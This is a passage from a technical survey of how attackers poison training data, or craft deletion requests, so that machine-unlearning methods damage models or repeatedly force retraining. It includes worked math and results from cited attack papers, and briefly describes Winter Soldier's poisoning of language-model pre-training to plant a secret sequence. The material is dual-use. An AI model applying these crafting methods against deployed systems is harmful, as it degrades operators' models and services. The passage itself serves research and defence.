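Now take a direction in which the retained loss has curvature c. The displacement is −g/c before the step and −(g/c)(1 − sc) after it. The excess retained loss, meaning the amount by which it exceeds its minimum, is half the curvature times the square of the displacement. The step therefore multiplies it by

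$$(1 - sc)^2$$

The step is perfect if s = 1/c. If sc is greater than 2, the factor is greater than 1 and the update makes the model worse than it was before. The table shows three directions for a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 1.

| Curvature c | Excess loss before the step | Excess loss after the step | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 81 |

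The example in the last row does the least harm while it is in the training set, but deleting it raises the excess loss 81-fold. During training, the retained data keep the example from moving the parameter much. The ascent step uses the example's gradient without accounting for this effect of the retained data.

A smaller step size would protect the third direction but leave almost all of the displacement in the first direction in place. No single step size suits directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100, and in large models they can differ by much more.

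It is also easier for an attacker to keep the planted example's gradient large where the other data's curvature, c, is high. Suppose that the example has a curvature of 1 and that, on its own, it would put the parameter at a distance d from $\theta_R$. After training on all the data, the example's gradient has size dc/(c + 1). To keep a gradient of 1, the attacker needs a distance of 2 if c is 1, but only 1.01 if c is 100. Where c is low, the model moves to fit the example and most of the gradient disappears. The ordinary poisoning attacks in the previous section exploited directions of low curvature, but an attack on gradient ascent can exploit directions of high curvature.

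### The influence step and leverage

The influence step avoids this problem because it divides by the curvature. It is still inexact because it uses the curvature of all the data, including the example being removed.

One example is a regression line through the origin, with slope t and loss ½(tx − y)² on each point. The training data are 99 points at (1, 1) and one planted point at (10, 11). The slope that minimizes the total loss is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 209/199, or about 1.0503. Retraining without the planted point gives a slope of exactly 1.

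The planted point's gradient at the trained slope is 10 × (10.503 − 11), or about −4.97, and the full-data Hessian is 199. The influence step therefore lowers the slope by 0.025, to 1.0253, which leaves about half of the planted point's effect.

The exact fraction is 100/199, the planted point's share of the total curvature. Statisticians call this share the point's leverage. For linear regression with several features, it is

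$$h = x^\top H^{-1}x$$

where H is the sum of $xx^\top$ over all the training examples. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for inputs unlike the others. It doesn't depend on the label: a point at (10, 10) would have the same leverage, but the retrained line already passes through it, so deleting it would change nothing.

When the loss is squared and a single point is removed, the influence step always leaves a fraction h of the point's displacement in place. In the earlier example with four numbers, h was 1/4.

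An operator who uses influence functions to decide which examples matter will therefore underrate those with high leverage. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) compares estimates of how much the loss on an example rises when that example is left out of training. As the leverage h approaches 1, the influence estimate is only about 2(1 − h)² times the true rise. Even at the planted point above, where h is about one half, the influence estimate is 0.124, while the loss rises by 0.376.

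An attacker can also evade a check on the leverage of individual examples by splitting one point into many. A hundred copies of (1, 1.1) have the same effect on the regression as the single point at (10, 11). Each copy has a leverage of only 1/199, but an influence step that deletes all of them leaves 100/199 of the displacement, the same fraction as for the single point.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, proved a similar result for classifiers such as logistic regression. The estimate for a group of identical examples is furthest below the actual effect when few other examples point in the same direction. They also tested 1,700 groups, each with up to a quarter of the training data, in each of five real datasets. The estimates were often far too small, but their rank correlations with the actual effects were between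 0.89 and 0.99.

Influence estimates may not rank groups this well against an attacker. On synthetic data, Koh and colleagues chose groups for which the influence estimate had the opposite sign from a more accurate approximation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) attributes the general underestimate to a correction factor that varies between examples and is always greater than 1. The estimates rank groups correctly only when these factors are roughly equal, and an attacker can make them unequal.

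With a squared loss, though, the full-data influence step can't increase the retained loss, whatever examples the attacker chooses. The full-data curvature is at least as large as the retained curvature in every direction, so the step is never too long. It may not remove all of the poison's effect, but the overshoot in the table can only come from an ascent step or a non-quadratic loss.

### When the curvature changes

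One remedy is to divide by the curvature of the retained data alone. In the regression example, that curvature is 99, and the step gives a slope of exactly 1. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues use this version, a Newton step, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020) and show that it is exact for least-squares regression.

For other losses, the gradient of the retained loss after the step equals the change in the Hessian between the starting point and some point along the step, multiplied by the step. The upper bound on this error grows with the square of the step's length, so an example that forces a long correction can leave a large error.

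The step can overshoot even in a logistic regression that ignores its inputs and has one parameter, the log-odds of a positive label. The retain set holds one positive and one negative example, so a model retrained on it predicts a 50% chance of a positive. When an attacker adds 19 more positives to the training data, the trained model predicts 20/21, or about 95%.

At that prediction, the loss on the retained data has a curvature of only 0.09, compared with 0.5 at its minimum. The Newton step divides the gradient by this small curvature, so it goes far past the minimum, and the updated model predicts a 0.09% chance of a positive. With the full-data Hessian, the step is too short and the prediction only reaches 89%.

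The attacker in this example supplies 19 of the 21 training examples. In this model, the Newton step moves the log-odds further from the retrained value only if at least about four fifths of the data are planted. An attacker would struggle to plant that much of a whole dataset, but in a model with many parameters it could be enough to dominate one parameter direction that few other examples affect, which might take only a handful of planted examples.

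Regularisation limits the problem by adding constant curvature. For logistic regression on n examples with inputs no longer than 1, Guo and colleagues bound the gradient that remains after the update by $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$, where λ is the regularisation strength. Halving λ quadruples the bound.

The bound's validity also depends on which Hessian the operator uses. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) adopts this bound for an attack that inflates it, but writes the update with the full-data Hessian. For a squared loss, an implementation of the printed formulas would give an error bound of zero, even though the full-data step in the regression example leaves half of the displacement.

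High leverage can also arise without an attacker. In ordinary linear regression, the examples' leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is high when a model has nearly as many parameters as examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step is not enough for certified removal in such cases. But *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) finds that one step plus well-calibrated noise gives both privacy and accuracy under a different definition of certification, suited to Gaussian noise. The two papers therefore disagree largely about how to measure the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one.

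### Repeated ascent, with and without a counterweight

Operators who use gradient ascent usually take many steps. In the regression example, a step size of 0.01 is almost ideal for the first step, which moves the slope from 1.0503 to 1.0005. But the planted point's gradient grows as the line moves away from it, so the second step takes the slope to 0.90, the third to 0.70, and the tenth to about −50. The operator gets no signal from the update to stop after the first step, because the loss on the planted point keeps rising, as it is supposed to under gradient ascent.

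A common safeguard is to minimise the retained loss minus ρ times the forget-set loss, so that the retained data pull against the ascent. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive the remaining error for linear regression. For one deleted example with leverage h, the new model's output on that example differs from the retrained model's by

$$\frac{\rho k}{1-\rho k}\;e, \qquad k = \frac{h}{1-h}$$

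where e is the retrained model's prediction error on the example. If ρ is 0.9, the slope in the regression example falls to 0. The same ρ applied to a single ordinary point at (1, 1.1) shifts the slope by less than 0.001. Once ρk reaches 1, the combined loss no longer has a minimum. With ρ = 1, this happens to any example whose leverage is at least one half.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish this amplification from a second quantity, which measures how much a change aimed at the forget set also changes outputs on the retain set. An operator can calculate both from the trained model before unlearning anything. For linear regression, this would reveal a dangerous deletion request.

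Ascent can also fail when the deleted data resemble the retained data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with an exponential loss. Suppose all the training examples are identical and the operator deletes some of them. The average loss on the rest is unchanged, so retraining with the same regularisation gives the same model, and the correct update is no change at all. But if a method descends on the average retained loss and ascends on the average forget-set loss, the two terms cancel exactly, and the remaining regularisation pulls the weight to zero.

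They prove that a similar failure occurs for a range of less extreme overlaps, in which the method's solution and the retrained model lie on opposite sides of the original model. Every step towards that solution then worsens the match with the retrained model, so stopping early reduces the harm but doesn't make the update helpful.

### When one ascent step provably works

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) prove in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that one step of gradient ascent can bring a linear classifier or a two-layer network close to a solution for the retained data.

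The proof relies on the kind of solution that training tends towards. With a logistic or exponential loss, a linear classifier that trains for long enough approaches the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. Its weight vector is then approximately a sum with one term per training example:

$$w \approx \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The deleted example's gradient points along its own input x, so an ascent step of the right size removes that example's term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, removing one term hardly changes the output on any other example, and the remaining sum is close to the maximum-margin solution for the retained data.

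The theorem has three main requirements. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths, the model must already be close to a widest-margin solution (for the network, a point that satisfies the same optimality conditions), and the step size must match the weight $\lambda_i$ of the deleted example. Melamed and colleagues tested the step-size requirement on a two-layer network with ten training points in 1,000 dimensions, and step sizes far from the matched value gave clearly worse results.

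The orthogonality requirement is very strict. For a linear classifier with m examples, the inner product of any two inputs can be at most 0.1/(4m). Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have inner products of around 1/√d, so with 1,000 examples, even a typical pair would meet this bound only if d exceeded a billion. The bound for networks is stricter. These conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so one step may also work well on data that don't meet them.

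An attacker can deliberately violate the theorem's conditions. The planted point at (10, 11) has an input ten times as long as the others and parallel to them. Checking input lengths would catch it, but not the hundred copies of (1, 1.1), whose inputs have ordinary lengths and overlap completely with the retained data. The theorem is therefore of little use for deliberately planted data, although it explains why ascent can succeed on a favourable dataset.

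The definition of success is also weaker than certified removal, since it requires only that the updated parameters point in nearly the same direction as an approximate solution for the retained data. A linear classifier has a unique widest-margin solution, so the updated parameters are close to what retraining would give. But a network can have many such solutions, and the update may approach one that retraining would not have found.

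### What the quadratic picture omits

In a deep network, the Hessian changes with the parameters and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so $H_R^{-1}$ no longer describes the distance to a retrained model. Even for two-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues had to add a correction to their proof because a small change in the weights can switch neurons on or off.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well their formulas apply to a small network trained on handwritten digits and to a classifier on top of frozen image features. For three methods that keep a retained-loss term, the predicted and actual changes in output on retained images correlated at 0.72 to 0.97. Although these tests used solutions very close to the retrained model, the predicted sizes of the changes were off by 25% to 84%. For pure gradient ascent, the correlations were only −0.11 to 0.29, and the formula was almost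 useless because nothing keeps the model near the point where the approximation is valid.

The Newton step is exact in linear regression, but it lost that advantage in the digit network, where it left an average difference of 0.73 in each raw class score when the operator deleted a whole class. On a language model with about a billion parameters, leverage scores modestly predicted which retained examples an update would disturb most, about as well as much simpler scores based on loss or gradient size. They did not predict how large the disturbance would be.

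A network that fits its training data almost perfectly differs from the examples above in another way: the planted example has hardly any gradient left. The first ascent step then does very little, however high the curvature. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyse this case by assuming that every example's gradient is zero at the trained parameters. They study updates that give weight α to ascent on the forget set and 1 − α to descent on the retain set. If we ignore the randomness of the batches, each update multiplies a small displacement in a given direction by

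$$1 - \eta\big[(1-\alpha)c_R - \alpha c_F\big]$$

where η is the step size and $c_R$ and $c_F$ are the average curvatures of the two sets. If $\alpha c_F$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)c_R$, the displacement grows with every update. A planted example with a negligible gradient can therefore still destabilise the model over many steps if its loss curves sharply. Chang and Khanna count leaving the original minimum as successful unlearning, but a model that leaves it need not end up anywhere near the retrained one.

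Experiments on larger networks confirm that ascent is fragile even without crafted examples. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues unlearned several forget sets from a nine-layer image classifier, using many combinations of settings, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. The most influential examples were the hardest to unlearn, and no setting worked for them. Some runs succeeded for ten random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which would be hard to find without retrained models for comparison.

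Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed a two-parameter classifier in which the operator deletes two of four identical examples. Gradient ascent on the deleted pair cancels the effect of the retained pair, so the model moves to a decision boundary that misclassifies the retained pair. That boundary is a local minimum of the loss on the retained data, so ordinary training from there does not return the model to the better boundary.

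## How a crafted example is computed

The planted point at (10, 11) was easy to choose by hand because the regression model has only one parameter. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 adjustable numbers, and each affects both what the model learns in training and the correction that the operator computes when deleting the photograph. Attackers therefore use gradients to optimise these numbers, much as developers do to train the model itself.

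### The attacker's problem

Let P be the planted examples, R the retain set and L(θ, P) the total training loss on both. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \Phi(\theta_U), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, P), \qquad \theta_U = U(\hat\theta, P, R)$$

Here U is the unlearning method and Φ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the unlearned model's loss on ordinary inputs. This is a bilevel optimisation problem because Φ depends on the solution of an inner optimisation. In principle, each candidate P needs a separate training and unlearning run before the attacker can score it. If the operator unlearns by retraining, U is a second minimisation. If the attacker only alters the copies in a deletion request, the model is already trained, so each candidate needs only an unlearning run.

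The set C contains the alterations that the attacker considers safe from detection. Marchant and colleagues start from genuine images, leave the labels alone and keep every pixel in its valid range. They usually also limit the sum of the pixel changes in an image to one twentieth of the number of pixels. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this equals turning about 39 black pixels white. They take a step along the gradient, replace the result with the nearest image that meets the limits, and repeat. About ten steps were enough to find good solutions.

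Some data can't change in small steps. For example, a link in a network is either present or absent. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) crafts fake accounts for graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network partly by their links. The method gives each possible link a strength between 0 and 1 and rounds only at the end, keeping the five strongest links of each account. Rounding after every step would erase small changes, such as a rise from 0 to 0.2.

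To take a step, the attacker needs the derivative of Φ with respect to p, the numbers under their control. By the chain rule, it has two parts:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dp} = \nabla\Phi(\theta_U)^{\top}\left[\frac{\partial U}{\partial \hat\theta}\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dp} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial p}\right]$$

The first part is the planted data's effect through training, and the second is their direct effect on the unlearning update. The hardest term to compute is $d\hat\theta/dp$, which is how much the trained parameters change when the planted data change slightly.

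### Implicit differentiation

As with influence functions, the starting point is that the gradient of the total loss is zero at the minimum. It stays zero as p changes and the minimum moves, so

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dp} + \frac{\partial}{\partial p}\nabla_\theta L = 0, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dp} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\nabla_\theta L$$

The formula gives the derivative without rerunning or recording the training.

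The implicit formula gives the correct derivative in the regression example. With 99 points at (1, 1) and a planted point at (10, y), the fitted slope is (99 + 10y)/199, so its derivative with respect to y is 10/199. The planted point's gradient at slope t is 10(10t − y), which changes by −10 for each unit of y, and the Hessian is 199. The formula therefore gives −(−10)/199 = 10/199, or about 0.050.

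The formula is exact for the label y, however far y moves, because the slope depends linearly on y. For the planted input x, the formula gives a derivative of −0.050 at x = 10. Moving x from 10 to 9 raises the slope by 0.050, as predicted, but moving it from 10 to 1 also raises the slope by only 0.050, when the formula predicts 0.45. The attacker therefore has to recompute the derivative after each small step.

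A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Attackers avoid this with Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction v:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta + \epsilon v) - \nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Each product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients. Let $b$ be the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the trained parameters. An iterative solver can use these products alone to find the $v$ for which $Hv = b$, and the training part of the derivative is then $-v^{\top}\,\partial_p\nabla_\theta L$. The same $v$ works for every pixel of every planted image, so the amount of computation hardly depends on how many numbers the attacker controls.

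Implicit differentiation suits the regularised logistic regression that Marchant and colleagues attack, because that model has a single minimum. They trained until every entry of the gradient was below one millionth, or for at most 1,000 iterations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that implicit differentiation is no longer guaranteed to be correct in deep networks. The Hessian may have no inverse, and approximating one usually reduces accuracy. The formula also describes only the minimum, so it can't account for the learning rate or for stopping early.

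### Differentiating through the steps

The alternative is to treat training as one long calculation and differentiate all of it, which researchers call unrolling. For gradient descent with step size η, the parameters and their derivatives develop together:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, p)$$

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dp} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dp} - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, p)$$

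Unrolling gives the correct derivative for a training run of any length, even one that stops before reaching a minimum. In the regression example with a step size of 0.001, the derivative of the slope with respect to the planted label is 0.010 after one step and 0.045 after ten, and it approaches 10/199 (about 0.050) as training converges.

When an example has thousands of pixels, working backwards from the outer objective through the training steps takes less computation, but it requires every intermediate state of the model. Engstrom and colleagues note that fully naive differentiation would need terabytes of storage even for a small model of handwritten digits. Some earlier work saved memory by differentiating only a few steps. In the regression example, differentiating only the last step of a finished run would give 0.010, a fifth of the true value.

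Unrolling suits unlearning because unlearning runs are much shorter than training runs. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) alter the images in a deletion request after the model is trained, so they only need to differentiate through the unlearning. Their unlearning methods make one pass in batches of 128 images, so gradient ascent on a request with fewer than 128 takes a single step. On one GPU, 1,000 rounds of adjusting the images took about 72 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 13 to 30 minutes for ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

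An attacker who doesn't know the unlearning algorithm can put a generic step in its place. Zhang, Wang and Wang assume one step of descent on the retained loss minus γ times the forget-set loss:

$$\theta_U \approx \hat\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L_R - \gamma L_P\big]$$

At the minimum of an unregularised training loss, the retained gradient is −g, where g is the gradient of the planted examples. The step is then $\eta(1+\gamma)\,g$, an ordinary ascent step. Computing this step takes only one extra gradient calculation and one differentiation through it. But an influence-based method moves the model by $H^{-1}g$, which can point in a very different direction from $g$, and many ascent steps can end far from where the first one led.

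### Metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues made it practical to differentiate through a whole training run, which gives what they call a metagradient. Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few model states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training with the same data order and random choices. It divides the run into k segments, then divides each segment in the same way as it works backwards. For T steps, storage grows in proportion to $k\log_k T$, and the attacker runs the equivalent of $1+\log_k T$ trainings. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that means storing around 64 states instead of 1,024 and running the equivalent of three trainings. Differentiating each step also takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

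Even an exact derivative can be useless if training is not smooth. In standard training, a tiny change to the data can lead to a quite different model, and the metagradients were often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues therefore look for smoother training procedures. To measure smoothness, they train three times, on the original data and on data moved one and two small steps in the same direction, and check whether each parameter changes in the same direction at both steps. A few changes to the network, including normalising values before the nonlinear operations and scaling down the final outputs, made training smoother with little loss of accuracy.

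They then tested the method on ordinary poisoning, without unlearning. The attacker could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, to raise the model's average loss on new images. In each round, they trained a new model from a random start on reshuffled data and moved the poisoned images along the metagradient. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Gradient Cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. That attack first picks a bad model and then builds data that make it a minimum of the training loss.

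An attacker can't make an operator choose a smooth training procedure, so it is more informative to test the same images in standard training, where they lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. This test still assumed a powerful attacker who knew the training data and procedure and could set pixels to any valid value, however odd the image looked.

The result weakens the view that deep networks are largely robust to small amounts of poison, since part of that apparent robustness came from poorly optimised attacks. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues use the same technique to optimise privacy canaries. The mathematics also allows an attacker to add the unlearning steps to the end of the training run and differentiate through both, but Engstrom and colleagues did not try this.

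### Holding the model fixed

The attacker can greatly reduce the computation by assuming that the planted examples don't affect the trained model. The attacker then trains once on clean data, sets $d\hat\theta/dp$ to zero and keeps only the examples' direct effect on the unlearning update. Marchant and colleagues call the assumption dubious, but it worked well in their experiments. In one comparison, computing the attack took 8.7 seconds, compared with 29 using the full derivative. The operator could process an average of 8.15 deletions before retraining, compared with 7.98 using the full derivative. The planted examples made up less than 1% of the data.

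The regression example suggests why it worked and when it might not work. The table gives derivatives with respect to the planted label at (10, 11).

| Quantity | Full derivative | With the model held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction made by the influence step | −0.025 | −0.050 |
| Slope after the influence step | +0.025 | −0.050 |
| Slope after one ascent step of size 0.1 | −0.45 | −1.00 |

Marchant and colleagues want a large correction, as in the first row. There the shortcut has the right sign but is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the planted point's leverage. This factor is about 2 here but close to 1 for an ordinary example. In the second row, the shortcut has the wrong sign. An influence step removes part of the effect that training on the point had, so an attacker who ignores that training counts only the removal. For ascent on this model, the shortcut has the right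 sign exactly when the step overshoots the retrained slope, which is what an attacker trying to cause damage would want.

Zhang, Wang and Wang pose the problem as a bilevel one, but their published algorithm also holds the model fixed, since it takes the trained parameters as an input and never retrains inside the loop.

### Gradient matching

Jonas Geiping and colleagues took another way round the inner problem in *Witches' Brew* (2021), an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen input. The attacker takes a model that is already trained and adjusts the planted examples until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient for the chosen input with the wrong label, $z^*$:

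$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z^*, \theta),\; \sum_{p \in P} \nabla_\theta \ell(p, \theta)\Big)$$

If the directions agree, every training step on the planted examples also lowers the loss on $z^*$, even though $z^*$ never appears in the data. The attacker needs second derivatives to compute how changing a pixel changes a gradient, but doesn't need to compute an inverse Hessian or retrain the model for each candidate.

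*Winter Soldier* (2025) applies the idea to the pre-training of language models. The attacker wants the model to learn a secret sequence of words that the training text does not contain. Words, like links, can't be changed gradually, so the method optimises a probability distribution over words and samples the poisoned text from it.

Gradient matching relies on the gradients staying aligned as the parameters change. Cosine similarity also ignores gradient length, so a well-aligned example may have a gradient too small to matter. The method is poorly suited to attacks on unlearning by gradient ascent, because overshooting depends on curvature, which comparing gradient directions doesn't capture.

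### When the attacker sees only outputs

Without the parameters, an attacker can't differentiate anything, but may be able to try small changes and measure the result. Write F(p) for the outer objective as a function of the planted or submitted data. Huang and colleagues draw a random direction Δ of length 1 and estimate the gradient as

$$\nabla F(p) \approx \frac{F(p+\Delta) - F(p-\Delta)}{2}\,\Delta$$

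The fraction approximates the slope of F along Δ. The average of the estimates over many directions points along the true gradient, but a single estimate is nearly at right angles to it. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a single estimate and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 numbers, so the cosine is around 0.006. For a hundred images, it is around 0.002. Huang and colleagues partly compensate by following several candidates at once and keeping the best.

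The results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy on retained images by an average of 39 points when the request contained ten images, but by only 12 points when it contained a hundred. When the attacker had full access to the model, the average drop was above 90 points for both request sizes.

The black-box attack also requires more access than its name suggests. Each value of F is the retained loss of a model that has already unlearned a trial request. To measure it on the real system, the attacker would need the operator to process thousands of trial deletions, undo each one and report the loss every time, which no ordinary deletion form allows.

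### Surrogate models and transfer

More realistically, the attacker can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, compute the examples on it, and hope that they work on the real model. They are most likely to work when the two models have similar gradients. For a convex model, similar training data are usually enough, because training on two large samples from the same source leads to nearly the same minimum. The operator of a digit classifier could process 19.0 deletions before retraining when Marchant and colleagues crafted their examples with substitute data, and 18.5 when they used the real data.

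Deep networks are less predictable. Huang and colleagues trained their own network on CIFAR-10, used it to craft deletion requests, and submitted them to a second network of the same design whose training details they did not know. Requests with ten images lowered the second network's accuracy on retained data by an average of 48 percentage points. Requests with a hundred images lowered it by less than 4 points, although requests of that size computed directly on the second network lowered it severely. Perhaps the larger requests were more closely fitted to features specific to the first network, but the experiment does not establish this.

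A crafted example may also have to work on an unlearning method that the attacker did not expect. Huang and colleagues crafted requests for plain ascent and for two variants that also protect the retained data, then tried each request on all three methods. The largest drop in accuracy was above 91 points in every combination. However, the three methods are similar. One variant adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, which has zero gradient at the trained parameters. The other adds the loss on the retained data, whose gradient there is usually small. All three methods therefore start with almost the same step, and for 20 images plain ascent takes only one step.

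The graph attack is a harder test, because Zhang, Wang and Wang optimised their fake accounts against ascent but also tested deleting them with two influence-based methods. On Citeseer, a graph of scientific papers, accuracy fell by about 50 points with the influence-based methods and by 32 with ascent. The accounts also worked on two other network designs. This suggests that a one-step surrogate can be good enough even when its formula doesn't match the victim's unlearning method. But the attacker had the whole original graph, and the researchers chose the optimisation's starting point according to the victim's method, using copies of existing members for the influence-based methods and random accounts for ascent. An attacker who didn't know the method could not have made that choice.

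## Examples that make deletion expensive

Some approximate unlearning methods keep a running bound on their own error and retrain the model when the bound grows too large. An attacker who makes the bound grow quickly can force the method to use most of the computation it was meant to save, without harming the model's accuracy or its privacy guarantee. Marchant and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 against Guo and colleagues' certified removal method for linear models, and compared it to a denial-of-service attack.

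### How certified removal works

Certified removal uses ε and δ to limit how well anyone can tell the updated model from a retrained one. Guo and colleagues require this limit to hold for every training set and every example in it, including crafted examples. An attacker therefore can't break the guarantee by submitting strange data, and can only increase the computation needed to maintain it.

Getting close to the retrained parameters is not enough. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each training example has a parameter to itself. Retraining without an example would leave its parameter at exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero value reveals that the example was once there. Their method hides such traces with noise, which it adds during training. The operator draws a random vector b, whose entries are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and minimises

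$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta^{\top}x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + b^{\top}\theta$$

where λ is the regularisation strength. To delete an example, the operator takes one Newton step, the influence update that uses the Hessian of the retained data. The step ends at a point $\tilde\theta$ where the gradient of the retained objective is usually small but not zero. This leftover gradient u is the gradient residual. If $L_R$ is the retained loss without the noise term, then

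$$\nabla L_R(\tilde\theta) + b = u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla L_R(\tilde\theta) + (b - u) = 0$$

The updated model is therefore exactly what retraining would have produced with the noise b − u instead of b. An observer can tell the two procedures apart only as well as they can tell b − u from b. With normally distributed noise, the guarantee holds as long as

$$\|u\| \le \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

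In their main experiments, Marchant and colleagues set ε to 1, δ to 0.0001 and σ to 10, which makes the limit about 2.28.

### The running bound

The operator doesn't measure the residual but calculates an upper bound on it. The residual equals the change in the Hessian along the step, multiplied by the step Δθ. In a linear model, the Hessian changes only because the curvature of each example's loss changes, and no example's curvature changes by more than γ‖Δθ‖ if the inputs are no longer than 1. For logistic regression, γ is 1/4. This gives

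$$\|u\| \le \gamma\,\|X\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\,\|X\Delta\theta\|$$

where X is the matrix of retained inputs and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. With each deletion, the operator adds the new bound to a running total, β. If β would exceed σε/c, the operator retrains from scratch with fresh noise and resets β to zero.

There is also a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the data, but it is too loose to be useful here. For a classifier trained on about 12,000 images of handwritten 3s and 8s, with λ at 0.001, the bound is about 83 per deletion and the limit is 2.28, so every deletion would force a retraining. Guo and colleagues found the data-dependent bound to be several orders of magnitude smaller. This makes the method practical, but it also means the running time depends on what users submit. The true residual is much smaller still, so an operator may retrain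 a model that is well within the limit.

With ordinary data, deletion is much faster than training. Deleting a digit took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training. For a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes, the times were 0.48 and 124 seconds. That classifier could process over 10,000 deletions before retraining, although the noise and regularisation lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

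### Crafting examples that use up the budget

The bound grows with the length of the correction Δθ, which varies greatly even among unaltered examples. In Guo and colleagues' data, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the longest corrections and typical ones the shortest. Marchant and colleagues use the projected gradient method from the previous section to alter ordinary examples slightly so that they need longer corrections.

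They tried three cost functions for the attacker to maximise. The first is the residual bound itself, without the constant γ. The second is the length of the correction, ‖Δθ‖, which avoids calculations over the retained data. The third is the length of the planted examples' gradient, which avoids both those calculations and the Hessian. The table gives the attack's computation time and the retrain interval, which is the number of deletions the operator can process before having to retrain. Each cell has two figures, the first calculated with the planted examples' effect on training and the second without it.

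| Cost function | Attack time (seconds) | Retrain interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residual bound | 39.2 / 24.4 | 6.96 / 7.08 |
| Length of the correction | 29.0 / 8.72 | 7.98 / 8.15 |
| Length of the gradient | 23.1 / 3.54 | 16.3 / 19.2 |

The gradient alone is a poor guide because a large gradient produces only a short correction where the loss curves sharply. The length of the correction accounts for this curvature and gives almost the same result as the full bound, so Marchant and colleagues used it for most of their experiments, ignoring the planted examples' effect on training.

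### How often the operator has to retrain

All the experiments used logistic regression. The datasets were the MNIST digits, a version with only 3s and 8s (Binary-MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and smartphone sensor readings of human activities (HAR). The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the noise vector b, and asked for the planted examples to be deleted one at a time. The retrain intervals below come from planting between 20 and 50 examples. The share of deletions that triggered retraining comes from planting and deleting 500.

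| Dataset | Retrain interval, ordinary examples | Retrain interval, crafted examples | Deletions that trigger retraining, ordinary | Deletions that trigger retraining, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.7% |
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.2% |
| HAR | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.4% | 9.4% |

In the retrain-interval tests, the planted examples changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points before any deletions, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice them.

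Guo and colleagues' timings for 3s and 8s allow a rough estimate of the total time. With ordinary examples, 500 deletions would take about 70 seconds, including three or four retrainings. With crafted examples, they would take about 620 seconds, roughly nine times as long. Retraining after every deletion would take 7,800 seconds, so even under attack, approximate unlearning would take less than a tenth of that time.

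Small changes to the images are enough to shorten the interval. On Binary-MNIST, changing each image by the equivalent of turning four black pixels white reduced the interval from 131 to 72.3, and a change equivalent to 39 pixels reduced it to 8.15. With no limit on the change, the interval fell only to 3.54, and the images no longer looked like digits.

The attacker also doesn't need the operator's data. In the Binary-MNIST comparison from the previous section, examples crafted on separate images from the same source gave an interval of 7.88, compared with 8.15 for those crafted on the real training data. This grey-box attacker still knew that the model was a logistic regression.

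### The trade between accuracy and resistance

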